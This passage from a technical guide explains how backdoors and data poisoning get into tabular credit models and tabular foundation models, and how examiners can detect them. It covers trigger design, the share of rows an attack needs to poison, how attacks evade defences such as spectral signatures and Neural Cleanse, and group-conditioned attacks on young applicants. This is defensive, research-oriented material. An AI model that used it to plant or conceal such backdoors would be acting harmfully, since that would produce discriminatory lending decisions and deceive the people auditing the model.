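The study also tested whether a trigger works better in a column that matters more to the model's ordinary predictions. The relation was clear in the particle-physics and artificial data but did not hold across all the datasets. On the Loan data, triggers in less important columns often worked better for two of the transformers. The choice of column could change the number of poisoned rows needed by a factor of twenty or more, but it made almost no difference once more than about 3% of rows were poisoned. An examiner therefore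 cannot limit the search to the columns that usually affect the lender's decisions most.

### CatBack and categorical columns

Most earlier attacks on tables changed only numerical columns. *CatBack*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, also changes categorical columns, such as housing or loan purpose. It gives each category a number based on how common the category is, calculates one set of shifts for all the columns, and then converts the shifted category numbers back into valid categories.

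The trigger is therefore a fixed change, and the value it produces varies from row to row. If it added 2,000 to the loan amount, one poisoned row might go from 3,000 to 5,000 and another from 4,500 to 6,500. Counting how often each value occurs in the training table would find the lender's rare code but could miss this kind of trigger.

*CatBack* used five public tables, none of which records lending decisions. The closest are Bank Marketing, which records whether customers took up a savings product, and a table of card transactions, about 0.2% of which are fraudulent. With 1% of rows altered, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of triggered rows in most tests.

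The next table compares three attacks on the two smallest datasets. *CatBack* alters 2% of the rows. "Random values" adapts the original image backdoor by setting about 8% of the columns to random valid values, which would be one of the 12 columns in Adult. "Common values" is the in-range attack from the transformer study.

| Data | Model | Random values | Common values | *CatBack* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
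| Adult | Three neural networks | 53.0–87.8% | 2.0–17.5% | 93.4–99.6% |
| Adult | XGBoost | 100.0% | 18.6% | 99.5% |
| Bank Marketing | Three neural networks | 73.0–96.0% | 24.2–78.1% | 88.2–100% |
| Bank Marketing | XGBoost | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |

The common-value attack may have had no effect on Adult. About 24% of the people in that table have the target label, so a clean model could produce rates as high as these. The attack may have failed because Adult has only five numerical columns, and their most common values, such as no capital gains and a 40-hour week, occur together in many genuine rows. Those rows would act as cover rows for everyone and train the model to ignore the trigger. *CatBack* does not test this explanation.

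For XGBoost, a random valid value worked slightly better than *CatBack*'s calculated trigger on both datasets. An attacker targeting a lender that uses boosted trees would therefore gain little success from calculating the trigger, though a calculated trigger might be harder to detect. Examiners have good reason to look for simple triggers first.

The attacker needs to know little about the lender's model. *CatBack* used a neural network to calculate the trigger it used against XGBoost. Even when the attacker could see only a tenth of the data, the success rate on XGBoost was 95% on Adult, 83% on Bank Marketing and above 99% on the three larger tables. The attack also had a success rate of 97% to 100% on models trained with Google's AutoML service, which gave no warning about the data. A lender that uploads a supplier's table to a commercial training service should not expect the service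 to find a backdoor.

*CatBack* simulated a change in the population by altering a quarter of the columns in part of the training data, then retrained the models. The attack's success rate fell to between 19% and 24% for one type of network but stayed above 91% for another.

Researchers have no agreed measure of how noticeable a trigger is in a table. For pictures, they can calculate how much the altered image differs from the original. *CatBack* proposes that a measure for tables should consider both how much each value changes and whether the usual relations between columns still hold. Changing an applicant's time in their current job from 2 years to 15 is a modest change within the column's range, but it is implausible if the applicant is 22. *CatBack* acknowledges that a domain expert may have to specify such relations for each dataset.

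### Example rows supplied at prediction time

A tabular foundation model is pretrained to predict labels for new rows using labelled examples supplied with the query, without retraining. A lender could give it 2,000 past loans with their outcomes and a new application, and get a prediction immediately. The labelled examples, called the context, serve the same purpose as an ordinary model's training data.

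Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested whether altered context rows can create a backdoor. They used two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, to classify network traffic as benign or malicious. They ran each test five times, with 2,000 context rows and 1,000 test rows. They wrote a trigger into some of the context rows and labelled those rows "benign". They then added the same trigger to malicious test rows and counted how many the model classified as benign.

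| Altered context rows | Traffic data | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 2,000 | CIC-IDS2017 | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| 10 of 2,000 | N-BaIoT | 100% | 99.7% |
| 40 of 2,000 | CIC-IDS2017 | 100% | 100% |

The base rate is negligible here, because the models correctly classified over 99% of traffic without the trigger, even when a fifth of the context rows carried it. Mislabelling rows without adding a trigger was less effective. With 20% of the context mislabelled, TabPFN-2.5 still classified about 99% of the CIC-IDS2017 test rows correctly, and TabICL 88%.

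The fixed trigger in these experiments set the chosen columns to ten standard deviations above their average. In German Credit, this would mean a loan of about 31,500 marks, when the largest in the table is 18,424. Nassiri and colleagues also tried weaker triggers but did not report the success rates for these separately, so the results do not show that 10 rows would be enough for a trigger made of ordinary values. Malicious traffic is also much easier to recognise than a borrower who will default.

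The attack's success rate of zero against XGBoost does not show that XGBoost is safer, because Nassiri and colleagues trained it on the clean version of the rows, without the trigger. The two earlier studies show what happens when XGBoost is trained on poisoned rows.

An attacker achieved much less when limited to choosing which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context. Nassiri and colleagues filled up to 20% of the context with rows that closely resembled the opposite class, and accuracy did not fall systematically. They tried only one way of choosing rows and measured overall accuracy, not harm to a particular group. Leaving out young borrowers who had repaid might still make a credit model rate young applicants as riskier.

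Example rows need the same protection as training data because changing them changes the model's decisions immediately. An employee could replace 10 rows in the morning and restore them in the evening. Comparing the model file with the approved version would not detect the change because the file would stay the same. A validation result applies only to the model with the rows used in that test. To reconstruct a disputed decision, the lender needs a record of the exact rows the model received, and it should restrict and log edit access to them. If software selects the rows from recent loans, the whole table it selects from needs the same protection. Nassiri and colleagues likewise recommend treating the context as security-sensitive and checking the origin of its rows and the quality of their labels.

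A lender faces similar risks when it uses a language model to generate artificial training data from example rows. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) studies how biased examples aimed at one group, such as bank customers under 30, affect the fairness of both the artificial data and the models trained on it. The attack has no trigger, but the bias comes from rows in a prompt, which a lender might not think to keep with its training records.

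### Group conditions in tabular data

No one appears to have published an experiment that plants a group-conditioned backdoor in a credit model and measures its spillover. The case for taking this threat seriously in credit scoring rests on two lines of evidence. Backdoors that ignore group membership work on tabular data, and Xue, Luo and their colleagues have shown that group-conditioned backdoors work in text models and in models that combine images and text. Several studies come close to combining a group-conditioned backdoor with tabular data.

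*TRAPDOOR* (2021) planted a trigger in models of genomic data that made them predict a person's gender instead of their usual output. It did this to detect bias in the dataset, and measured how accurately the triggered model predicted gender. At the lender, a trigger of this kind could turn the credit model into an age detector that denies young applicants and approves older ones. If it recognised age perfectly, all 2,000 older applicants who are normally denied would get loans, an effect of −25 points outside the target group. This backdoor would therefore change decisions for older applicants, which a group-conditioned backdoor should not do.

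Lounici, Önen and colleagues, in *BlindSpot*, used German Credit and three other datasets to test a way for owners to recognise stolen models. The owner chooses subgroups by a secret rule and trains the model to treat them differently. To check a suspect model, the owner compares the share of positive decisions outside a subgroup with the share inside it:

P(positive | outside) / P(positive | inside).

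The method uses a group condition but no trigger, and it reduced accuracy by less than 2%. An examiner who finds an unexplained difference between subgroups in a purchased model should therefore consider that the vendor may have added it to mark ownership. Even then, the model would still treat applicants in that subgroup differently.

Other attacks on tables also target groups without a trigger. Jagielski et al. and Rose et al. poisoned subgroups of the Adult data. *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025) used Adult and three other tables, including one called Default, to study participants who sabotage a jointly trained model. When the model used an aggregation method designed to protect fairness, one malicious participant increased the demographic parity gap by 16.74% and two increased it by 26.10%, while overall accuracy barely changed.

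A trigger can also be any sign that an application is artificial. Some tools explain a model by submitting many slightly altered applications and tracking how the output changes. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* examines an attack in which the model uses a protected attribute on real applications but switches to a harmless column when the input looks like one of these probes. In the paper's German Credit test, the protected attribute was gender and the harmless column was the share of income that goes towards the loan. Because the model discriminates by default and the trigger only conceals this, comparing real decisions by gender could still expose it.

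An experiment on credit data would have to measure the trigger's effect on each group, with the base rate subtracted, and compare it with the effect of the same values on a clean model. It would also have to show that approval rates and errors on ordinary applications stay close to those of the clean model, because otherwise a standard fairness test might find the backdoor.

The number of altered rows matters most. Backdoors that ignore group membership needed 3% of a table or less, while backdoors that target one group in text and face data used about 15% of the data. The experiment would have to show whether an age column lets a credit model separate the groups with far less than 15% of the rows altered.

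It should therefore test the same table with and without that column, over several training runs, and report results separately for applicants aged 25 to 29 and those aged 30 or over.

German Credit is too small to reliably test a backdoor that targets young applicants. It has 190 applicants aged 25 or under, so a 30% test set would contain about 57 of them. A measured success rate of 90% would be uncertain by about 8 points either way, and altering 1% of the training rows would mean altering seven. Sex would be an even worse choice of group, because a later correction found that one code covers both single men and women who are or have been married, so the sex of almost a third of the applicants can't be recovered. Give Me Some Credit is large enough and includes age, but all its columns are numerical, so testing a trigger like the lender's loan-purpose code would require another dataset.

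## Checking the training data

An examiner who has the lender's training table can look for the altered rows directly. Suppose the table holds 100,000 past applications, 20,000 of them from people under 25, and a broker supplied 5,000 rows in one batch. The examiner does not yet know that somebody has written the rare loan-purpose code into 1,000 rows of that batch. Of these, 500 are poisoned rows for applicants under 25, all labelled "deny". The other 500 are cover rows for older applicants with their correct labels, a quarter of which are "deny".

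### Where each batch came from

The easiest check, which needs no statistics, is to record who supplied each batch of data, when it arrived, and which people and programs could have changed it before training. If the lender computed a hash of each file on arrival (a short code that changes whenever the contents do), the examiner can tell whether anyone has edited the file since. The hash can't detect edits made before then, so the examiner should also compare a sample of rows with the original applications.

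Counting values in each batch reveals more than counting them across the whole table. The code appears in 20% of the rows in the broker's batch and almost nowhere else. Across the whole table it appears in 1% of rows, and at that rate it might be mistaken for the code of a minor loan product.

*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* points out that an outsourced trainer who planted a backdoor will not hand over the poisoned rows. A clean training table is therefore weak evidence that a model trained elsewhere has no backdoor.

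### Odd values, duplicates and wrong labels

Next, the examiner lists each column's smallest, largest and rarest values, and checks whether each row follows the rules that connect columns. A trigger that combines ordinary values can pass both checks.

General-purpose outlier detectors, which score how unusual a whole row is, may not help with the rest. *CatBack* tried two on a copy of the Adult census table in which 520 of 26,048 rows were poisoned. Isolation Forest flagged 520 rows, all clean. DBSCAN flagged 94 poisoned rows and 14,204 clean ones, so it was about three times as likely to flag a clean row as a poisoned one. This is probably because the attack keeps its altered rows close to each column's most common value, which can make them look more typical than genuine ones.

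An attacker may copy genuine rows and change only the code and the label, so a search for exact copies will miss these pairs. The examiner should ignore the label and one other column at a time, and look for rows that match on everything else. Many matches will be unrelated to an attack, since duplicates can be common. Nassiri and colleagues removed 722,725 exact duplicates, 41% of the rows, from one public table of network traffic. A pair deserves attention when its labels differ and the same value in the ignored column keeps appearing in the rows labeled "deny". If the attacker overwrote rows instead of copying them, the originals may survive in an older backup.

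For loans that the lender granted, the examiner can compare each label with the repayment record. About 70% of young applicants would normally have the label "approve", so about 350 of the 500 poisoned labels should contradict the record. Unpoisoned tables also contain wrong labels, for instance after a disputed debt, so the examiner can compare the rate of disagreement for each value and group with the rate in the whole table. This check misses cover rows and poisoned rows with correct labels.

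### The trace of a group condition

In training data with a group-conditioned backdoor, the label depends on the group far more at one column value than at others. To find that value, the examiner sorts the rows by combination of code, age group and label.

| | Under 25 | 25 or over | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows with the code | 500 of 500 denied (100%) | 125 of 500 denied (25%) | 75 points |
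| All other rows | 5,850 of 19,500 denied (30%) | 19,875 of 79,500 denied (25%) | 5 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two differences:

*I* = 75 − 5 = 70 points.

To test it, the examiner asks how far *I* could stray from zero by chance if the true difference among rows with the code were also 5 points. Since 625 of those 1,000 rows carry the label "deny", the two rates would then be about 65% and 60%, and the standard error of their difference would be

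√(0.65 × 0.35/500 + 0.60 × 0.40/500) = 0.031, or 3.1 points.

The other 99,000 rows add almost nothing to this uncertainty. The observed interaction is about 23 standard errors from zero, which rules out chance.

A logistic regression with a young × trigger term tests the same thing and can adjust for income, debt and other columns. The examiner should compare how well the model fits with and without the term (a likelihood-ratio test). Dividing the coefficient by its standard error, the default in most software, works badly here because no young applicant with the code has the label "approve", so the coefficient has no finite estimate. The usual fix, adding half a row to every cell, puts the coefficient only 5.5 standard errors from zero.

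The signal weakens quickly when there are fewer rows or group membership is less certain. The right-hand column of the table below uses the proxy from the earlier example, which flags 80% of young applicants and 10% of older ones. In the bottom row, three of the ten cover rows have the label "deny", and the probabilities come from Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts.

| Altered rows | Age recorded | Proxy only |
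|---|---|---|
| 500 poisoned, 500 cover | 70 points, 23 standard errors | 50 points, 16 standard errors |
| 10 poisoned, 10 cover | Probability by chance 0.003 | Probability by chance 0.07 |

Without even a proxy, all that remains is the code's higher denial rate, which looks like that of any risky type of loan.

With very few rows, a simpler comparison can be more sensitive. If 30% of young applicants normally have the label "deny", the chance that all ten young applicants who share a code have it is about six in a million. But this test also flags a legitimate code that is associated with default at every age.

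### Honest interactions and repeated tests

Real data contain interactions that nobody planted. Suppose the table includes 2,000 young students, 45% of them labelled "deny" because they have little income, and 400 older students, 25% of them labelled "deny" because most study alongside a job. If the "deny" rate among other applicants is 5 points higher for the young than for the old, the interaction is 15 points, or 5.6 standard errors. Correcting for chance won't remove this alarm, because the pattern is real.

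If the student effect is genuine rather than planted, adjusting for income and employment should shrink it. It should also appear in most batches and years, and young students with higher incomes should be denied less often. In the poisoned rows, every label is "deny" regardless of income, and all the rows come from one broker. A genuine product sold by one broker could look similar, so the original applications matter more than any of these statistics.

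Searching the whole table creates another kind of false alarm. With 20 columns, ten values in each and five ways of defining the group, the examiner runs 1,000 tests, and about 50 will fall below a probability of 0.05 by chance. Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests lowers the threshold to 0.00005. The attack with 500 poisoned rows is still well below this threshold, but the attack with ten has a probability of 0.003 and is missed. An attack with twenty poisoned and twenty cover rows would be detected, since its probability is less than one in a million. If the examiner also tests every combination of values from three columns, the number of tests rises to 5.7 million and even those forty rows are missed.

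Bi and colleagues warn that small groups are "easy to discover by chance" and that testing a pattern on the data that suggested it overstates the evidence. One remedy is to search half the table and test the findings on the other half, although a rare group may be missing from one half. They also describe a method from cluster analysis that generates artificial data without any groups and runs the whole search on it. A lender could keep its columns, draw new labels from a model without interactions, and repeat the search a few hundred times. A real finding should be larger than the largest finding from nearly every run.

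### Spectral signatures

The tests so far examine columns, but other methods examine a trained network's representation of each row, the list of numbers it computes just before the answer. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) starts from the idea that a network amplifies the trigger because the trigger strongly predicts the label. Poisoned rows may therefore differ from clean ones in the representation even when they look ordinary in the table.

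The method trains a network on the suspect data and then handles each label separately. For all rows labelled "deny", it subtracts the average representation and finds the direction *v* in which the remaining numbers vary most. Each row receives the score

((*R*(*x*) − average) · *v*)²,

where *R*(*x*) is the representation of row *x*. If the examiner believes that at most a share *ε* of the rows is poisoned, the method removes 1.5 times that many, taking the highest scores, and retrains the network.

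Tran and colleagues prove that a cutoff along *v* separates most poisoned rows from clean ones if the squared distance between their average representations is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *σ*² is an upper bound on the variance within each set. In the lender's table, the 500 poisoned rows are 1.9% of all rows labelled "deny" (*ε* = 0.019), so a distance of about 18*σ* is enough. With only ten poisoned rows, the required distance is about 125*σ*. The method can work at smaller distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

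In tests on photographs, 250 poisoned pictures among 5,000 of one class were enough to plant a backdoor. The method often removed every poisoned picture, and after retraining, the error rate on pictures with the trigger was within one percentage point of a clean network's. The method failed on raw pixels, so it needs the internal representation that a neural network learns. Boosted trees don't learn one, so a lender that uses them would have to train a separate neural network on the same data to run the check.

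### Cover rows and SCAn

Cover rows weaken methods of this kind. Without them, the model's representation of a poisoned item depends mostly on the trigger, so poisoned items are easy to separate from genuine ones. When *Demon in the Variant* put the trigger on random pictures that belonged to no class, the backdoored models gave at least 98.7% of them the target label. With cover pictures, the representation also depends on the rest of the picture, and the representations of poisoned pictures overlap with those of genuine members of the target class.

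Activation clustering splits each class into two clusters and checks how separate they are. On traffic signs, with the method set to catch 95% of infected classes, its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 77.5% when the attack included cover pictures.

*Demon in the Variant* proposes statistical contamination analysis (SCAn) as a remedy. SCAn assumes that each representation is the sum of a centre that depends on the class and a variation that follows the same distribution in every class.

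1. Compute the representations of a small trusted set and of the whole training set.
2. Use the trusted set to estimate how representations vary around their centres.
3. For each class, fit a single centre.
4. Divide the same class into two subgroups with separate centres. Start from a random division, estimate the centres, reassign each item, and repeat until the division settles.
5. Calculate *J*, which measures how much better two centres fit than one.
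6. Compare *J* across classes and flag any class whose value is far from the median.

SCAn's false-alarm rate was 0.15% under the same attack and 95% setting. In one test, a trusted set of 0.3% of the data was enough.

The last step cannot work for a model with two labels. SCAn takes the distance of each class's *J* from the median, divides it by 1.4826 times the median distance, and flags results above 7.39. The median of two values is their midpoint, so both labels are equally far from it and always score 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, proved this for Neural Cleanse, a test of the finished model that uses the same rule, and the same algebra applies to SCAn. For an approve/deny model, the lender would need to compare *J* with something else, such as its value for the same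 label in trusted tables of similar size.

SCAn's other assumptions are also doubtful for credit data. Applicants who default may vary in more ways than those who repay, and nobody has tested the method on tabular data. Even for images, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* that about 60% of the features they examined did not follow the bell-shaped distribution that SCAn assumes. They also report that when SCAn screens inputs one at a time, it needs about 50 triggered inputs before it becomes reliable.

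### Results on tabular models

*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* compared three defences and found spectral signatures the most effective. On TabNet, a neural network for tables, poisoned rows usually had clearly different scores from clean ones. The exception was the in-range trigger on the particle-physics data, where the trigger's values already pushed a clean model towards the target label. When the attack was designed to evade the defence, the separation mostly disappeared. It remained visible in the forest-cover data, but a label with no poisoned rows showed a similar pattern, so an examiner could have flagged the wrong rows.

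Spectral signatures failed against *CatBack* in more than 75% of cases, even though the test assumed the defender knew the exact share of poisoned rows. In most cases the scores were similar for every label, so the method also removed clean rows and reduced accuracy.

*CatBack* reports that its attack escaped Neural Cleanse and Beatrix as well, but much of the evidence is uninformative. Four of its five main datasets have two labels, and most of the scores on those four are 0.67 for Neural Cleanse and −0.39, the natural logarithm of 0.67, for Beatrix. Any two-label model gets these scores, clean or backdoored, because of how they are calculated. The low scores on the seven-label forest-cover data are better evidence.

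Neither study used cover rows or a group condition. Judging from the image results, spectral signatures would probably do worse against the lender's backdoor, so a table that passes the check may still be poisoned.

### Legitimate rows that a screen removes

Screens that discard unusual rows can remove a larger share of small groups than of large ones. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) describes screens that remove rows too far from the centre of the rows with the same label, and gives the example of a threshold that removes 30% of the data. Applicants who recently moved to the country and have short local credit histories and unusual jobs may be far from any centre, so these screens may remove them.

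Screening the training data can even remove genuine rows and keep poisoned ones. Jagielski and colleagues give an artificial example using TRIM, a defence that repeatedly drops the rows a model fits worst. The 30 poisoned rows outnumbered the 20 genuine rows of one group, so the model learned the false label and TRIM discarded the genuine rows as errors. Their impossibility theorem rests on the same confusion between poisoned and genuine rows. In their tests on faces, spectral signatures removed 15% of the training data but caught only 45% of the poison, and the loss of accuracy in the attacked group grew from 22.2 to 29.0 points.

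Screening the training data for poisoned rows can do harm even when there has been no attack. In *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) applied a screen to clean Adult data that removes rows far from their nearest neighbours with the same label. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.4%, and the gap between men and women in true-positive rates (the share of actual positives that the model gets right) widened from 3.8 to 4.8 points. The change in the gap is small enough to be chance, but the data contained no poisoned rows, so the screen had no benefit to offset any harm.

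The examiner measures the side effect by counting the rows removed in each group and under each label. Suppose 2,000 of the lender's 100,000 rows belong to recent arrivals, 500 of whom defaulted. A screen removes 3,000 rows, including 600 from recent arrivals. That is 30% of the group, compared with 2.4% of everyone else. If 550 of the 600 had repaid, the group's default rate in the remaining data rises from 25% to 32%, and the model will overestimate the risk of lending to recent arrivals.

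The examiner should then train one model on the full table, one on the screened table, and one on the full table with the same number of rows removed at random. Comparing each group's error and approval rates across the three models separates the effect of losing these particular rows from the effect of having less data. The test rows must not come from the screened table, because a test set without unusual people would hide the damage from screening.

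Xu and colleagues propose screening within each combination of group and label, so the method compares a young applicant's denial only with other young applicants' denials. This also makes the poisoned rows in the lender's data easier to detect, because the 500 rows make up 7.9% of young applicants' denials but only 1.9% of all denials. The method removes one suspicious set at a time, retrains, and keeps the removal that most improves accuracy and fairness on trusted data. With a rare trigger, both measures would barely change, so the lender has to test with the trigger added.

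### Retraining without the suspicious batch

Once the broker's batch looks suspicious, the examiner should set it aside, keep an unaltered copy, and retrain the model on the other 95,000 rows with the same program and settings. The examiner then compares the models on the same 10,000 test applications as before, each with and without the code. Two control models show whether retraining alone, or removing any 5,000 rows, would have changed the result. The denial rates might look like this:

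| Model | Under 25, no trigger | Under 25, trigger | 25 or over, no trigger | 25 or over, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 90% | 25% | 37% |
| Retrained on all rows | 30% | 89% | 25% | 36% |
| Retrained without 5,000 random rows | 30% | 88% | 25% | 37% |
| Retrained without the broker's batch | 30% | 32% | 25% | 26% |

Here the trigger's effect on young applicants drops from 60 points to 2 only when the broker's batch is missing, so the batch caused the rule. The examiner should repeat each run with several random starting values, because a single run can mislead. If denials of young applicants had risen in the two columns without the trigger, the batch would also have contained genuine information about them, and the lender might restore the 4,000 rows without the code after checking them against the original applications.

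The remaining 2 points may have a cause other than more poisoned data. Without the batch, the training data contains almost no examples of the code, so the model's treatment of it depends on how the lender's software converts categories into numbers. If the effect had stayed near 60 points, the examiner would have to check other batches for altered rows, then check the training program and any pretrained model it starts from.

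## Testing the finished model

An examiner often has only the finished model, because a vendor supplied it without its training data. The usual fairness test runs such a model on a sample of ordinary applicants and compares denial rates by age. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 carries the trigger and 20% of applicants are under 25. In a sample of 10,000, the expected number of young applicants with the trigger is

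10,000 × 0.001 × 0.20 = 2

and the chance that the sample contains none is 0.9998^10,000, or 13.5%.

Two such applicants would barely change the group's denial rate. The model denies 30% of young applicants anyway, so on average the backdoor adds 1.2 denials to about 600. That raises the rate by 0.06 percentage points, well within its 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2 points. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.06 points would take about 2.2 million young applicants, and the examiner would still need to know what the rate would have been without the backdoor. In the main test by Xue and colleagues, the accuracy gap between the groups on ordinary comments rose only from 2.7 to 3.2 points. To find a rule like this, the examiner has to search for the trigger.

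### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion is a search for a small change to the input that pushes many inputs to one label. For a label *y*, the search minimises

average of ℓ(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) + *λ* × size(*δ*)

where *δ* is the change, ℓ is the error measured against label *y*, and *λ* is the penalty on large changes. The best-known version, Neural Cleanse, repeats this for every label. In a clean model, turning every approval into a denial should take a large change. A backdoor creates a shortcut, so the change needed for the target label is unusually small. In a picture, size can mean the number of altered pixels, and in a table the number of altered columns.

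*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-year programme on detecting backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew larger. The alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, was faster and worked best on small models when the detector had reference models for comparison. A technique that worked on one kind of data often failed on another.

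Trigger inversion can also go wrong with ordinary backdoors. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) identifies two causes. The trigger's signal may be too weak to stand out if the attacker poisoned few rows, and a clean model may look backdoored if a label has strong natural features. Credit models are prone to the second error because one column, such as the risk grade, can dominate a clean model's predictions. The paper proposes suppressing each label's natural features during the search, which leaves mainly the trigger's contribution. A lender could approximate this by not letting the search change income, debt and other columns that dominate its decisions, but the search would then miss a trigger in those columns.

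Neural Cleanse cannot single out a label when there are only two, and it also did badly on tabular data with more labels. *CatBack* tested it on three types of network trained on the seven-label forest-cover table, where a score above 2 counted as an alarm. It missed all three backdoored networks, which scored 0.003, 1.52 and 0.005. Their clean counterparts scored 0.009, 0.67 and 1.91.

### Why a group condition weakens the search

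Without the trigger, the lender's model approves 1,400 young applicants and 6,000 older ones. Assuming the trigger turns no denials into approvals, it reverses 1,200 of the young applicants' approvals and 960 of the older applicants', or 29% of the total. An ordinary backdoor that affected everyone as strongly as this one affects young applicants would reverse 86%. A search that scores candidate triggers on all applicants together would therefore rank the real trigger below a change such as setting income to zero, which might reverse 80% of approvals even in a model with no backdoor. With no spillover, the real trigger would score only 16% in such a search. When the search scores it on young applicants alone, it reaches 86%.

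Ma and colleagues predicted this weakness for backdoors conditioned on a feature such as a smile, because most existing defences rely on statistics calculated for a whole class. Xue and colleagues tested for it with backdoors conditioned on a demographic group. They trained 50 clean text classifiers and 50 backdoored ones for each of three attacks, then ran two trigger-inversion detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, on all of them.

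| Backdoor | Flagged by PICCOLO | Clean models flagged | Flagged by DBS | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, rare words as trigger | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Ordinary, sentence structure as trigger | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Group-conditioned | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

Overall accuracy was 94% to 99% on the ordinary backdoors, but 54% for PICCOLO and 58% for DBS on the group-conditioned one. Since half the models were clean, a detector that flagged nothing would have scored 50%. The detection rates are more informative. PICCOLO caught 12% of the backdoored models (95% interval about 6% to 24%) and DBS caught 18% (about 10% to 31%), so both clearly missed most of them. PICCOLO flagged six backdoored models and two clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

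Each detector used 20 clean examples per class. At the lender, 20 approved applicants would include about four under 25, too few to reveal a trigger that works mainly on that age group.

Xue and colleagues then modified PICCOLO to search for a trigger within each group separately. Accuracy rose to 70%, but they tested only ten clean and ten backdoored models. The 95% interval for 14 correct answers out of 20 is 48% to 85%, and coin tosses would do at least as well about 6% of the time. They don't report detections and false alarms separately for this test. The idea is sound, but the experiment is too small to show how much it helps. The method also requires the examiner to guess which attribute defines the group.

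### A search suited to tables

A table has few enough columns that an examiner can test many changes to their values directly, without the gradients that trigger inversion uses on neural networks. Direct testing therefore also works on boosted trees, where gradient methods don't apply.

1. Draw 200 real applicants under 25 and 200 older ones, and record the model's score for each.
2. Write one candidate value into one column of all 400 applications and score them again.
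3. Calculate the average shift in each group and subtract one from the other.
4. Restore the applications and repeat with the next value, then with pairs of values.
5. Test the candidates with the largest differences on other applicants.

If the model returns a probability, the examiner should compare the shift in log-odds between the groups. A difference indicates an interaction. If the model returns only decisions, the examiner can use the previously defined effects inside and outside the group.

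With 20 columns and ten values or bands in each, there are 200 single values. There are 190 pairs of columns, each with 100 combinations of values, for a total of 19,000 combinations. Three columns give 1.14 million. Testing each value or combination takes 400 predictions.

| Columns changed | Candidates | Predictions | Time at 10,000 a second | Time at 10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 80,000 | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours |
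| 2 | 19,000 | 7.6 million | 13 minutes | 8.8 days |
| 3 | 1.14 million | 456 million | 13 hours | 1.4 years |
| 4 | 48.5 million | 19.4 billion | 22 days | 61 years |

The slower speed might apply if the lender can use the model only through a vendor's online service. An examiner should therefore ask for a copy that runs on the lender's own computers, even if the vendor will not explain how the model works.

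The examiner would find the lender's loan-purpose code in the first eight seconds if they try every permitted code, not just the ten most common. With 200 applicants in each group, the difference between the two effects would be 48 points, give or take 8.

A weaker backdoor could be indistinguishable from chance differences. After 1.14 million comparisons, a result has to be about 5.5 standard errors from zero to be convincing. If a change causes the model to reject 30% of both groups, that threshold is a difference of 25 percentage points. Retesting the 1,000 most suspicious candidates on the other 9,600 applicants takes 9.6 million predictions and lowers the threshold to about 6 points.

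In the experiments in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, triggers made of each column's smallest value worked best, followed by those made of the largest. Altering at most 0.4% of the rows gave a success rate near 100% on almost every model and dataset. Columns with tightly clustered values tended to make better triggers than those with evenly spread values. The examiner should therefore try each column's minimum and maximum as well as a value from each band. *CatBack*'s trigger adds a fixed amount to a column, so the examiner should also try adding and subtracting fixed amounts.

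If the attacker targeted tenants, a comparison by age would show only a diluted effect. For example, if half of young applicants and a quarter of older ones rent, and the trigger adds 60 points for tenants and nothing for owners, the average shifts would be 30 points for young applicants and 15 for older ones. The difference by age would be 15 points, whereas a comparison by housing would show 60. An examiner who keeps the result for every applicant can regroup them by housing, income or job without making more predictions, although 400 applicants may include too few members of a small group.

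### What the search misses

If the examiner tests only 5,500 to represent all loans from 5,000 to 6,000, they will miss a rule that requires exactly 5,013. Trying all 20,000 possible whole amounts, with 400 predictions for each, takes 8 million predictions, or about 13 minutes at 10,000 predictions a second. Two columns with 20,000 values each have 400 million pairs, and testing every pair the same way would take about half a year.

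Exhaustive search is impractical for longer triggers, since five columns give 1.55 billion combinations, which would take nearly two years to test. A faster method keeps the 100 most suspicious pairs of values and tests each pair with every possible value from a third column, which adds only 18,000 candidates. However, this finds a three-column trigger only if two of its values already have a noticeable effect without the third.

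Changing one column also creates impossible applicants, such as 22-year-olds with 15 years in their current job. The training data contained no such rows, so the model may give them extreme scores, and the search could then find a large difference between age groups even in a model with no backdoor. Discarding impossible rows removes these false alarms, but it also hides any trigger that relies on an impossible combination. The lender can block those triggers by rejecting impossible applications before they reach the model. The examiner then only has to search the combinations that pass the lender's checks.

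### Reading trees and scorecards

Examiners can inspect the internals of some models, which avoids much of the guesswork. With an applicant's other details fixed, a boosted tree model gives the same answer for every loan amount between two neighbouring cutoffs. If its trees split loan amounts at 300 different points, the examiner needs to try only 301 amounts, one from each interval. A trigger that responds only to an exact amount, such as 5,013, requires a cutoff just below it and another just above, and two cutoffs so close together would be worth investigating.

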